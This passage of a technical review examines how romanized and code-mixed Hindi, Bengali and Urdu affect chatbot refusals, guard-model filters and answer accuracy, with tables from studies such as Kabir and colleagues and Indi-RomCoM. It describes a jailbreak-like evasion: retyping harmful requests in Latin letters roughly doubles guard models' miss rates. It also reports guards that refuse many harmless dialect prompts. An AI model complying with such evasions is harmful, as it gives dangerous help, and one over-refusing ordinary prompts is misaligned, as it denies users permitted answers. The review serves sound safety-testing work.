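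Confusion alone could explain the drop, with no special role for tokenization. In some of the refusals the researchers read, a model claimed that the user had supplied no text. One of these refusals, in Gujarati, was a reply to a prompt that did contain a passage.

Broken formatting is another possible explanation, because the scoring program counts malformed answers as abstentions. Suppose a model complies with 75 of 100 tasks in native script, refuses 15 and gives 10 malformed answers. In Latin letters, it complies with only 42. The same success rate of 0.42 could result from 48 refusals and 10 malformed answers, which would mean the model refuses more often, or from 15 refusals and 43 malformed answers, which would mean only that it makes more formatting errors.

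Even this depends on how the researchers calculated the rate. For seven of the 12 models, the success and abstention rates add up to more than 1, so they can't both be shares of the same replies. Sarvam's, for example, are 0.96 and 0.85. Perhaps the success rate leaves out abstentions, although this isn't in its definition. If the romanization test also left them out, malformed answers cannot have lowered the rate directly, and the models must have refused a larger share of the tasks on which they gave a decision. Among other inconsistencies, Llama 3.3 70B has a success rate of 0.978 in the main results and 0.45 in a later table used to check whether a smaller sample gives the same answer.

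Some simple additions would separate these explanations:

- **Broken format:** Count the decisions to comply, refuse and abstain in each written form, with malformed answers in a separate column. The existing outputs should be enough for this.
- **General reluctance:** Romanize the plain harmless tasks as well. If refusals rise just as much there, the models are not reacting to the adversarial wording.
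- **Confusion:** Ask each model to translate the romanized passage into English, and compare success rates only on passages that it translates correctly. If the rate still falls, confusion is not the main cause.
- **Tokenization:** Write each romanized passage in several plausible spellings that split into different numbers of tokens. If fragmentation is responsible, the rate should change with the number of tokens.

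None of these would show whether romanization makes harmful answers more likely. To find out, testers have to send harmful requests in each form and read the free-text replies.

### Harmful requests in three forms of Bengali

Kabir and colleagues did this with Bengali prompts from existing safety datasets. Their test set includes 1,037 requests that they class as harmful or severe. A translation model, instructed to change only the script, converted each one to Latin letters. For the mixed form, software replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones and left the rest in Bengali script, so the effects of mixing and romanization can be measured separately. Two judge models scored every reply, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the percentage of replies that complied with the request.

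| Model | Bengali script | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2 | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 23.3 | 29.6 |
| TigerLLM (a Bengali model) | 39.8 | 35.4 | 21.9 |
| Command A+ | 32.0 | 34.9 | 17.8 |
| Average | 35.8 | 36.6 | 34.0 |

When text was romanized, refusal rates rose by 3 to 9 points in four models and fell by 14 and 18 points in the other two, so the average barely changed. If the forms are treated as separate samples, the margin of error is about 4 points. The increases for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 exceed this margin, and those for Gemma and Llama are borderline.

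The models with large decreases probably couldn't read the text. The test set also includes insulting or provocative prompts that don't ask for harmful help, which a model should answer usefully or safely. When these prompts were romanized, Command A+'s share of appropriate replies fell from 71% to 25%, and TigerLLM's fell from 76% to 33%. The share changed by less than 4 percentage points for each of the other four models.

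Their replies to the harmful requests support the same conclusion. Command A+'s share of appropriate replies, mostly refusals or safe redirections, fell from 81% to 69%, whereas greater caution should have increased its refusals. Its compliance also fell, so at least 13% of its replies to romanized requests were neither appropriate nor compliant. These were presumably confused.

The absolute percentages in the table overstate the danger. Across the six models, an average of 36% of replies to harmful requests in Bengali script counted as compliance and 78% as appropriate, so at least 14% counted as both. Only 5% to 22% of replies gave material or direct help. The differences between forms are more informative, though nobody checked the romanized or mixed prompts by hand. The two main judges also agreed only moderately on whether a reply was appropriate (a kappa of 0.56).

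Mixing languages raised the average by less than a point. Mixing with English also had a small effect in speech, which suggests that Latin letters may matter more than mixing in prompts like those in the Hinglish studies. The comparison is rough, because word-by-word replacement ignores where bilingual speakers switch languages, and much of the mixing was with Hindi or Urdu rather than English.

Confusion can also make a model look safe on mixed prompts. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a volunteer team's tests of Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, on harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. About 30% of the replies were confused, meaning they were in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise, or were incoherent. If replies were labeled only as safe or unsafe, 96% would count as safe, but the model refused only 66% of the prompts.

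### Variation between native scripts

Safety already varies a good deal between Indian languages in their native scripts. In *IndicSafeEval*, which used persuasive harmful prompts, Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, had a harmful-response rate of 68% in Hindi, 38% in Marathi, 26% in Bengali and 23% in Punjabi. *IndicSafeEval* warns that the low rates in Punjabi and Marathi may reflect weak language ability. Not all of the harmless responses were garbled text, since the judge recorded explicit refusals for 60% of the Bengali prompts and only 15% of the Hindi ones, but a model can also refuse a request because it doesn't understand it.

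In another experiment, the researchers told a model to reply in English to Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, and the harmful-response rate rose from 69% to 82%. This suggests that the model understood many of the prompts but wrote Punjabi too poorly for some of its answers to count as harmful. A user could remove that protection by asking for an answer in English.

Stronger models don't always follow this pattern. On prompts about physical harm, GPT-4o mini's rate was 35% in Hindi, 53% in Bengali and 52% in Punjabi. Hindi, which has the most training data of the three, had the lowest rate, as one would expect if the model understood all three languages but had learned to refuse more reliably in Hindi.

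In IndicSafe, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri compared labels for the same prompt in 12 languages. All 12 matched in only 12.8% of cases. A perfect match across 12 languages is a demanding standard, so the rate can be this low even when labels are far from random. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it only about 12% of the time (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12). The judge's mistakes and the overlap between the "safe" and "refusal" labels also break matches. On a looser measure of consistency, the ten models scored between 58% and 85%. Labels still vary across languages, so a tester should measure the effect of romanization separately for each language.

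### Distress that a model doesn't notice

Some messages need a careful reply even though they contain no harmful request. For example, a user may express passive suicidal ideation, which is a wish to be dead or not to wake up, without a plan to act on it.

A romanized message from someone in distress may not ask for anything dangerous, so there may be nothing to refuse. A good reply recognises the distress, responds with care and encourages the person to contact someone who can help. A flat refusal is a bad reply, and a cheerful answer to the literal words may be worse. Understanding the message correctly is the most important part of the task here, whereas a model that misreads a request for dangerous instructions usually does little damage.

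People often express distress indirectly, which makes spelling and context matter more. "Bas ab thak gaya hoon" ("I'm just tired now") could follow a long day at work or a worrying message. A model that only looks for alarming words will miss the difference, and it may not recognise even those words when they are typed in Latin letters.

Models may miss harm even in text they can read. In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked five models to label Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then to translate the posts into English and label their own translations. Each model labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts as normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in translation. Some translations may have made a post sound harsher. Where they did not, the model understood the post well enough to translate it but still missed the abuse. Results on hate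 speech are only indirect evidence of how models handle distress, but *Script Gap* similarly warns that models may appear to understand romanized health messages without acting on them reliably.

Tests that treat refusal as the goal can hide this problem. Kabir and colleagues put one dataset's mental-health prompts in their "harmful" class, for which an appropriate reply is a refusal, a safe redirection or information that only reduces harm. Both a supportive answer and a curt refusal can pass under this rule. A test of distress needs a separate score for whether the model detected the distress and offered suitable support. It also needs matched everyday messages, such as ones about tiredness after work, to measure how often the model raises a false alarm. Training the model to refuse more would not fix a poor result and could make it worse.

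### Why the studies disagree

The table shows how the main comparisons differ. Each range covers the models in a study and, for Banerjee and colleagues, both prompt sets. A positive number means the rate is higher in the second form.

| Study | Task | Forms compared | Reply that counts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Harmful | English, Hinglish | Harmful answer | +11 to +69 |
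| Aswal and Jaiswal | Harmful | English, Hinglish | Harmful answer | +6 to +41 |
| Kabir and colleagues | Harmful | Bengali script, romanized Bengali | Any compliance | −18 to +9 |
| *IndicJR* | Harmless | Native script, romanized | Agreement to do the task | −64 to 0 |

For tests that use harmful requests, most of the disagreement makes sense if the harmful-response rate is split into two parts:

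harmful-response rate = share of requests understood × share of those that get a harmful answer

If a model gives no harmful answers to requests it doesn't understand, which is roughly true, its overall rate of harmful answers is the share of requests it understands multiplied by the share of those it answers harmfully. An unfamiliar written form can reduce the first share and increase the second. Suppose a model understands 95% of requests in native script and answers 30% of those harmfully, for an overall rate of 28.5%. In Latin letters, it answers 36% of the requests it understands harmfully. If it still understands 92% of requests, the overall rate rises to about 33%. If it understands only half, the rate falls to 18%, even though its refusals have become less reliable.

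Changing a prompt's written form therefore raises the harmful-response rate when the model can read the new form but has learned to refuse less reliably in it. In Aswal and Jaiswal's study, the models gave relevant replies to at least 89% of the Hinglish prompts, so misunderstanding did little to lower the rate. The four models whose compliance rose in Bengali also seem to have read the romanized text well. Command A+ and TigerLLM did not seem to, and their rates fell.

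The studies also used different baselines. The Hinglish studies compared mixed prompts with English, the language of most safety training. Kabir and colleagues used Bengali script as their baseline, where refusals may already have been weaker, so their increases of 3 to 9 points leave out any loss of safety between English and Bengali. The Hinglish studies also tested older and mostly smaller models, and their English and mixed prompts may not have matched, so their larger increases are probably not a good guide to the effect of romanization today.

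The formula does not apply to *IndicJR*'s main result, which measures how often models agree to do harmless tasks. A fall in that rate could come from models misunderstanding the prompt, refusing too readily or treating the wording as adversarial, and possibly from broken formatting. Such a fall is not evidence that romanization protects users, and it doesn't contradict the increases in the other studies.

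Protection that comes from confusion is also unlikely to last. If a developer improves a model's reading of romanized Bengali but not its refusals, its harmful-response rate could rise. Testers can show how far it might rise by reporting a range. Tiny Aya Global's harmful-response rate was about 4%, and another 30% of its replies were confused. If a later version understood every prompt and otherwise behaved the same, its rate could be anywhere from 4% to 34%, depending on how many of the previously confusing requests it refused.

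## Toxicity filters and guard models

A filter can block a harmful Hinglish request or the reply to it, even when the chatbot would comply. But filters may be the weaker safeguard. In the Bengali tests by Kabir and colleagues, romanization changed the chatbots' average rate of compliance with harmful requests by less than two percentage points but roughly doubled the share of unsafe prompts that two dedicated guard models let through.

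### How to test a filter

A tester runs unsafe and harmless texts through the filter in each written form and calculates two error rates:

miss rate = unsafe texts passed / all unsafe texts

false-alarm rate = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts

Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but also flags every safe text. A simple way to combine them is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of unsafe texts caught. A perfect filter scores 100 points, and one that flags at random scores 0.

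Most papers report F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe and recall (R) is the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags. F1 depends heavily on the share of unsafe texts in the test set. If 90% of the texts are unsafe, a filter that flags everything has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95. If 1% are unsafe, which is closer to ordinary traffic, the same filter has an F1 of about 0.02.

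Testers should also count how often a filter's label changes when the same request is written in a different script. Suppose a filter catches 70 of 100 unsafe requests in Devanagari and 70 of the same 100 in Latin letters. The miss rate is 30% in both scripts, but if the filter catches only 50 of the requests in both, its label differs on 40. A user can retype a blocked request in the other script, so the filter reliably stops only 50.

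### Perspective API and its closure

The first filters for Hinglish screened social media posts. In 2018, Bohra and colleagues published a collection of Hindi–English tweets labelled for hate speech. The HASOC competitions, which began in 2019, gave research teams shared sets of posts to classify, including some in Hindi. Urdu and Bengali got less attention. When Kara-Isitt and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from nine years of a leading workshop on online abuse, they found six to eight on Hindi or Hinglish and none on Urdu or Bengali.

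These datasets are only partly relevant to chatbots, because a hate-speech filter has to detect text that attacks someone, but a user can politely ask a chatbot for help with a crime.

The best-known public filter is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for "toxicity", meaning rudeness likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists Hinglish as a supported language, separately from Hindi. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a model that reads text as bytes rather than as word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which should make it less sensitive to unusual spellings. The model beat strong alternatives in its developers' tests, some of which used code-switched text.

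According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop running after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. A team that relies on Perspective's Hinglish scores has only the rest of December to run a replacement alongside it on the same text.

### What guard models learn from

Developers build newer guard models by further training language models on labelled prompts and replies. The table compares three that cover at least one Indian language.

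| Guard model | Built on | Training data | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | Qwen2.5 7B (main version) | 1.91 million samples in 17 languages | Hindi |
| CultureGuard | Llama 3.1 8B | Part of a set of 386,661 samples in 9 languages | Hindi |
| IndicGuard | Gemma 3 4B | About 25,000 training samples in each of 11 languages | Ten, including Hindi, Bengali and Urdu |

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) machine-translated an English safety dataset to get 1.47 million samples, then added 0.43 million real conversations between people and chatbots. The conversations may well include some Hinglish, but the paper doesn't report how much. Guard models and general language models labelled the data.

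In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tried to make translated data fit each culture. A language model picked out English samples tied to a particular place, about a quarter of the total. Another model replaced the local details, for example swapping an American identity document for an Indian one, and Google Translate then translated the result. To catch translation errors, the researchers translated each sample back into English and kept it only if its safety label was unchanged. The resulting guard model is also called Nemotron Safety Guard.

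To build IndicGuard, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) translated samples from the CultureGuard dataset into ten Indian languages with Google Translate. They say IndicGuard covers code-mixed language more deeply than CultureGuard, but they describe no step that mixes languages or romanizes text. The CultureGuard paper does not describe one either. Both models therefore learned Hindi mainly from machine translations, which are normally in Devanagari with standard spelling.

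Developers report good results for their own models. PolyGuard's F1 for harmful prompts is 0.87 on its own test set. CultureGuard averages 0.84 over several multilingual tests, compared with 0.83 for PolyGuard and 0.64 for Llama Guard 3, a widely used model from Meta. IndicGuard averages 0.88 across its 11 languages, with 0.89 for Hindi and 0.88 for Bengali, but its test set is translated from the same source as its training data. None of these results separates romanized from native-script text.

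The PolyGuard paper reports tests on mixed-language prompts in which Yoo and colleagues combined about eight languages, none of them Hindi. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 0.94 in English to 0.89 on the mixtures, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 0.80. MD-Judge, another open guard model, fell from 0.91 to 0.50. Almost all the prompts are unsafe, so precision is probably close to 1, and an F1 of 0.50 would then mean that MD-Judge caught only about a third of them. Perspective API fell from 0.54 to 0.33. Its score was low even in English, probably because it is designed to detect rudeness and many harmful requests aren't rude.

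### IndicGuard's zero false alarms

XSTest is an English test of over-refusal that contains both unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard wrongly refused 0% of the harmless prompts, but other figures in their paper contradict this.

IndicGuard reportedly rejected 58.57% of the unsafe prompts and 58.44% of all prompts, and its overall accuracy was 58.67%. If it handled every harmless prompt correctly and the test contained a normal share of them, its overall accuracy would be much higher than its accuracy on unsafe prompts. XSTest has 450 prompts. All the published percentages fit a calculation that treated 449 of these as unsafe and one as harmless:

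- 263 / 449 = 58.57% of "unsafe" prompts rejected
- 263 / 450 = 58.44% of all prompts rejected
- (263 + 1) / 450 = 58.67% overall accuracy

The 0% over-refusal rate therefore seems to be based on a single prompt. The standard version of XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If Bramhecha and colleagues used that version, the 263 rejections must include at least 63 harmless prompts, so the true over-refusal rate was at least 25%.

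### The same Bengali prompts in three forms

Kabir and colleagues provide the best test so far of how written form affects guard models. Their test set has 1,351 unsafe prompts, which include offensive prompts and the harmful requests they sent to chatbots, and 698 harmless prompts. Each prompt appears in Bengali script, in romanized Bengali, and in a mixed form that is still mostly in Bengali script. They ran three guard models on the prompts without any replies. The last column of the table is the share of unsafe prompts caught minus the false-alarm rate.

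| Guard model | Form | Missed | False alarms | Caught minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | Bengali script | 32.7% | 2.3% | 65.0 |
| | Mixed | 35.2% | 2.4% | 62.4 |
| | Romanized | 60.4% | 5.6% | 34.0 |
| IndicGuard | Bengali script | 30.3% | 10.6% | 59.1 |
| | Mixed | 32.3% | 9.9% | 57.8 |
| | Romanized | 62.9% | 4.7% | 32.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Bengali script | 57.3% | 1.0% | 41.7 |
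| | Mixed | 60.1% | 1.0% | 38.9 |
| | Romanized | 51.8% | 19.8% | 28.4 |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts when they were typed in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3 became worse at telling unsafe text from harmless text in Latin letters, although it appears to improve because it flagged more of the offensive and harmful prompts. It flagged no more of those labelled severe, and its false alarms rose from 1% to almost 20%. Mixing Indian languages with English had little effect on any of the three models, by the measure in the last column.

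In ordinary traffic, where unsafe messages are rare, these error rates would produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 messages were unsafe, then at the rates in the table PolyGuard would catch 67 of them in Bengali script and flag about 230 harmless messages. In romanized Bengali it would catch 40 and flag about 550 harmless messages, or about 14 for each unsafe one it caught.

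PolyGuard also often changed its label when the same prompt was written in a different form. It labelled 77.6% of all prompts correctly in Bengali script, but only 53.8% correctly in all three forms. So it labelled nearly a quarter of the prompts correctly in Bengali script but incorrectly in at least one other form.

The miss rates are probably overstated, because some prompts labelled unsafe are safe. Kabir and colleagues assigned labels by category, without reviewing each prompt, and classed every prompt about "prompt leaking" (getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions) as harmful. A published example from this category in another Bengali dataset only asks what protection the chatbot has against such attacks, so a filter would be right to pass it. The unsafe total also includes 314 offensive prompts that don't ask for harmful help. Excluding them changes little, and PolyGuard's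 miss rate would still rise from about 31% in Bengali script to 57% in Latin letters. Doubtful labels can't explain this increase, because each prompt has the same label in every form.

The false-alarm rates are less reliable. Of the 698 harmless prompts, 576 are shopping complaints that the researchers made by putting negative product reviews into templates. One reads, in English, "Dissatisfied with the overall durability. How should I ask the seller for help?" Few filters would flag this. But Llama Guard 3 flagged 138 of the harmless prompts when they were in Latin letters. At least 16 of these must have been shopping complaints, because only 122 of the harmless prompts are not.

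### Guards and chatbots together

A prompt that the guard misses does no harm if the chatbot refuses it, so Kabir and colleagues also worked out how often a harmful request would get past both the guard and the chatbot. PolyGuard would lower GPT-4.1 mini's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 44% to 20% in Bengali script, and from 53% to 32% in Latin letters. The guard would block a smaller share of the romanized requests, and the chatbot also complies with them more often.

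Llama Guard 3 would bring GPT-4.1 mini's romanized rate down further, to 28%, but with the false alarms described above. In Bengali script, PolyGuard and IndicGuard also blocked over 60% of the offensive prompts, for which Kabir and colleagues expect the chatbot to give a useful or safe answer. The guard test counts these blocks as successes even though they prevent such answers, so a developer has to decide what the filter is for before choosing one by its score.

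Gemma 4 31B, a large general-purpose model, missed 47% to 49% of the unsafe prompts in every form but had almost no false alarms. On romanized text, the share of unsafe prompts it caught minus its false-alarm rate was 50.5 points, well above any of the guard models. It was less effective at filtering its own replies. When Kabir and colleagues simulated a system that refused whatever Gemma had labelled harmful or severe, compliance with romanized requests fell only from 41% to 34%, while PolyGuard would have reduced it to 27%. One likely reason is that a model that fails to classify a request as harmful also tends to answer it, whereas a separate guard makes different mistakes. The self-filter also let through anything Gemma had labelled only offensive.

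### Training on one form and testing on another

Kabir and colleagues then trained their own guard, BanglaShield. It is built on MuRIL, a small language model for Indian languages, and sorts prompts into four levels: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. To see how well training on one form carries over to the others, they trained versions on a single form and tested each on all three. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four levels, out of 100. A model that labelled everything safe would score about 13.

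| Trained on | Tested on Bengali script | Tested on romanized | Tested on mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script only | 87.2 | 39.4 | 76.3 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| Mixed only | 81.2 | 42.9 | 85.9 |
| All three forms | 87.8 | 84.4 | 88.3 |

The script of the training data mattered far more than language mixing. A guard model trained on Bengali script lost 11 points on text mixed with English and 48 on romanized text. Training on mixed text, which contains some English words in Latin letters, raised the romanized score by only 3.5 points. A model trained only on romanized text did badly on Bengali script.

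This happened even though MuRIL's original training included pairs of sentences in native script and in Latin letters. That earlier exposure to romanized text was evidently not enough for the guard's safety training in one script to carry over to the other.

Training a guard model on more languages probably does not remove the need to train it on mixed and romanized text. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of training languages from two to four, CultureGuard's average F1 for prompts across 17 languages rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Going from four to twelve added only another 0.01. The model had evidently learned something about harmful requests that it could apply in languages it had not trained on. But the data in this experiment were translations in each language's usual script, so they would not have taught the model to read words spelled by sound in Latin letters.

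Hindi–English training data in Devanagari would therefore probably do little to help a Hinglish guard with messages in Latin letters. Developers should romanize their Hindi safety data and add romanized text that mixes Hindi with English. They should also keep the native-script data, since the version trained on all three forms did best on each.

That version's lead over the other guards is smaller than it appears in the headline results. It passed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any form, but its training data came from the same six sources as the test set and was labelled by the same rules. It could also have learned that a prompt built on a shopping-complaint template is always safe. The other guards had neither advantage.

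The paper gives no false-alarm rate for BanglaShield, but its F1 score for safe prompts and its miss rate imply about 17 false alarms among the 698 harmless prompts in Bengali script, and about 23 in Latin letters. BanglaShield labelled every templated shopping complaint correctly, so the false alarms must all be among the other 122 harmless prompts. Its false-alarm rate on those prompts was therefore about 14% in Bengali script and 19% in Latin letters.

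Two other features of the experiment probably made romanized text easier for the guard than it would be in practice. The same program romanized the training and test prompts, so their spelling followed the same patterns. The version trained on all three forms also had three times as many examples as the others, although they were versions of the same prompts. A test on messages that people typed would show how much of the 84.4 depends on familiar spelling.

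### Six forms of Bengali

BanglaShield's test has no prompts that are both mixed and romanized, the usual form of Hinglish. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) includes this form, which they call Banglish, along with standard, romanized, mixed, misspelled and dialect Bengali. Their guard is much simpler than a language model. It counts short strings of letters and words in the prompt, adds hints such as the Bengali spelling of common romanized words, and calculates the probabilities that the prompt is unsafe, safe, or sensitive but harmless.

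The guard refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. It also holds a prompt for review as too uncertain if no label has a probability above 0.55. For example, a prompt with probabilities of 0.40 for unsafe, 0.35 for safe and 0.25 for sensitive is below the refusal threshold, but the guard still holds it, and the user gets a fixed refusal or a request for clarification instead of an answer.

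The table compares BanglaVeilGuard with two other guard models on the same prompts. The Nvidia model is probably CultureGuard.

| Guard model | Unsafe prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BanglaVeilGuard | 88.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 55.2% | 13.3% |
| Nvidia Nemotron guard 8B | 41.7% | 35.6% |

The false-alarm column does not include the effect of BanglaVeilGuard's review rule. With the guard in front of a chatbot, users were refused on 39% to 44% of harmless prompts, depending on the chatbot, and on 61% to 73% of harmless prompts written in a regional dialect. People who write in a dialect would find such a chatbot close to unusable, though the guard rarely let an unsafe dialect prompt through.

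The evidence for the other forms is thin. Hassan and Hossain describe a test set of 354 prompts, 204 of them unsafe, but the percentages in the table fit a smaller set of 96 unsafe and 90 harmless prompts. For example, 88.5% is 85 out of 96, but no whole number out of 204 gives that percentage. Only one of the guarded chatbots, TigerLLM, seems to have been tested on all 354. In that test, 3 of 41 unsafe prompts got past both the guard and the chatbot in standard Bengali, 3 of 41 in romanized Bengali and 2 of 16 in Banglish. The romanized result is consistent with Kabir and colleagues' finding that a guard can handle a form it was trained on. The Banglish sample is so small that its result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3.5% to 36%.

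The romanized prompts also don't look like real typing. The conversion rules often drop vowels, so the word for "kindness", which Bengali speakers would write roughly as "onugroho", becomes "onugrh". BanglaVeilGuard had an unfair advantage because it was the only guard trained on this spelling.

Hassan and Hossain report that Claude Opus 4.8, with no guard, gave unsafe responses to 93.8% of the unsafe prompts. This figure is not a credible measure of harm, because their program counted any reply without a recognised refusal phrase as unsafe. They also limited replies to 128 tokens, which they acknowledge may have cut off refusals. This dataset also labels the harmless question about protection against prompt leaking "unsafe", so an ordinary helpful answer to it would have counted as a successful attack.

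### Urdu posts and their translations

In the Urdu study by Kara-Isitt and colleagues, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave 16% to 18% of posts a different label after the posts were translated into English. Two smaller open models did so for 27% and 32% of posts. Most of the changes did not involve abuse that the model had missed in Urdu. GPT-4o changed its label on 18.0% of posts, but only 2.4% went from "normal" in Urdu to "hateful" or "offensive" in English. The other changes were from "hateful" or "offensive" to "normal", or between "hateful" and "offensive".

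Translation itself seems to cause many of these flips. The researchers also translated 125 posts into English twice, once with Google and once with an open model. The larger models gave both translations the same label only 77% to 86% of the time, so their labels differed about as often between two English translations of a post as between an Urdu post and its translation.

The study provides limited evidence about Latin letters because Kara-Isitt and colleagues did not compare any post in Urdu script with the same post in Latin letters. Labels changed least in the Roman Urdu posts and in those mixing Roman Urdu with English, which the researchers tentatively take as a sign that Latin letters narrow the gap. That would be the opposite of the Bengali result. But these posts came from different datasets, and the researchers converted the mixed dataset's emotion labels into harm labels.

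A model can also give both versions of a post the same wrong label. In the study, all five models labeled 1,216 posts as normal that human annotators had marked as hateful. Nobody has reviewed those annotations, so some may be mistaken, but there are enough of these posts that consistency shouldn't be taken for accuracy.

PURUTT, a parallel collection of Urdu and Roman Urdu comments, should make it possible to compare the two scripts directly. In *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, Zubair, Saeed and Asif (2026) trained language models on PURUTT's more than 72,000 annotated comments to detect hate speech in Roman Urdu.

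### What this means for Hinglish

The effect found in Bengali probably runs in the same direction in Hinglish but differs in size. PolyGuard, CultureGuard and IndicGuard were all trained on Hindi that was largely machine-translated, so they have the same mismatch between standard spelling and spelling by sound. But PolyGuard's training data included Hindi and no Bengali, and more Hindi than Bengali text is available for training the underlying models. A guard can also use the English words in a Hinglish message. It may do nearly as well as on plain English if the harmful part of the request is in English, but the English words may not help much if that part is in Hindi.

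Roman Urdu should be a closer guide to Hinglish than Bengali is. Everyday Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar and vocabulary and differ most visibly in script, so they can be hard to tell apart in Latin letters. For example, "Aap kaise hain?" ("How are you?") is the same in both languages. Toxic comments in Roman Urdu could be useful training data for a Hinglish filter, although the insults and the groups they target differ between India and Pakistan.

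Indi-RomCoM includes a toxicity task on romanized mixed text, but a chatbot's guard model still needs direct testing on harmful requests and a realistic range of harmless ones. Template complaints are too easy as harmless examples, because Hinglish has many harmless phrases that contain violent words. The ordinary advertisement "Diwali dhamaka sale" literally means "Diwali explosion sale", and "chill maar" means "relax", though "maar" on its own means "hit". Friends also insult each other affectionately, as in "Kamine, party kab de raha hai?" ("You rascal, when are you throwing a party?"). Whether a filter should flag such banter depends on whether it screens for rudeness or danger, so testers should score banter separately from plainly harmless phrases.

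Each harmless phrase in the test set should also appear in Devanagari and as an English phrase with a similar meaning. If a filter flags "dhamaka" in both scripts, it is reacting to the word, but if it flags the phrase only in Latin letters, the spelling or the script is the more likely cause. The set has to be fairly large, because even 300 harmless messages with no false alarms would only show that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%.

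The Bengali tests of guard models cover only prompts, but a service can also screen replies. A guard that misses a harmful Hinglish request may still catch the harmful answer if the chatbot replies in English, but if the reply is also in romanized Hinglish, the guard could miss it for the same reason. Testers should also run the guard on the chatbot's replies and report results separately by the reply's language and script.

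## Whether answers stay correct

A chatbot that refuses every harmful request can still answer ordinary questions wrongly because it lacks a fact, reasons badly or ignores an instruction. For example, a user might type "Ek dozen kele 60 rupaye ke hain. 5 kele kitne ke honge? Hinglish mein batao" ("A dozen bananas cost 60 rupees. How much would 5 cost? Tell me in Hinglish"). The model has to know that a dozen is twelve, work out that 60 / 12 × 5 = 25, and reply in Hinglish. If it replies "Five bananas would cost 25 rupees", it has got the price right but not followed the language instruction, so a score of zero would not be evidence that it can't do the sum.

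Most tests of mixed and romanized text measure reasoning or instruction-following. There is very little direct evidence on whether models get facts wrong, or invent them, more often in Hinglish than in English.

### Seven tasks in romanized mixed text

The broadest test is *Indi-RomCoM*, in which Das and colleagues ran 19 models on seven tasks. The models had to complete word analogies, break questions into smaller ones, solve school maths problems, recognise paraphrases, classify product reviews as positive or negative, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and label toxic text. These tasks test reasoning and language understanding and require little factual knowledge. Every prompt told the model to reply in the language and script of the input, so the benchmark tests instruction-following too.

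Each of the seven tasks has 100 English items. Das and colleagues mixed each item separately with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil at three levels, for a total of 8,400 mixed items (700 × 4 × 3). The table shows, as percentages, the average accuracy of six of the models and the share of replies to mixed prompts that the researchers counted as English.

| Model | English | Light mixing | Medium | Heavy | Replies in English |
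|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 35.9 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 54.1 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.6 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 19.7 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 92.0 |

Sixteen of the 19 models did worse with heavy mixing than in English. Claude's drop of 7.5 points is probably real, since the margin of error is about 5 points even if the English and mixed items are treated as separate samples of 700. Accuracy was highest in Hindi and lowest in Gujarati. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by about 6 or 7 points, but it helped almost as much in English, so Claude's gap shrank only from 7.5 to 7.0 points.

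The paper also concludes that accuracy falls severely as mixing increases, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Claude lost 7.5 points in total, 5.3 of them at the lightest level of mixing and only 2.2 more between light and heavy mixing. The rows for Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B are also unreliable because they are identical to one decimal place in every column, which is almost certainly a copying error.

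### How heavily each task was mixed

Das and colleagues label their levels of mixing 25%, 50% and 75%. These are targets for their own version of the CMI, which is the share of replaceable English words that were actually replaced. Most tasks fell far short of the targets.

| Task | Replaced, light | Replaced, heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.4% | 14% |
| Product reviews | 3% | 9% |
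| Paraphrases | 8% | 20% |
| Maths | 8% | 15% |
| Breaking up questions | 18% | 37% |
| Word analogies | 42% | 50% |
| Toxic text | 85% | 98% |

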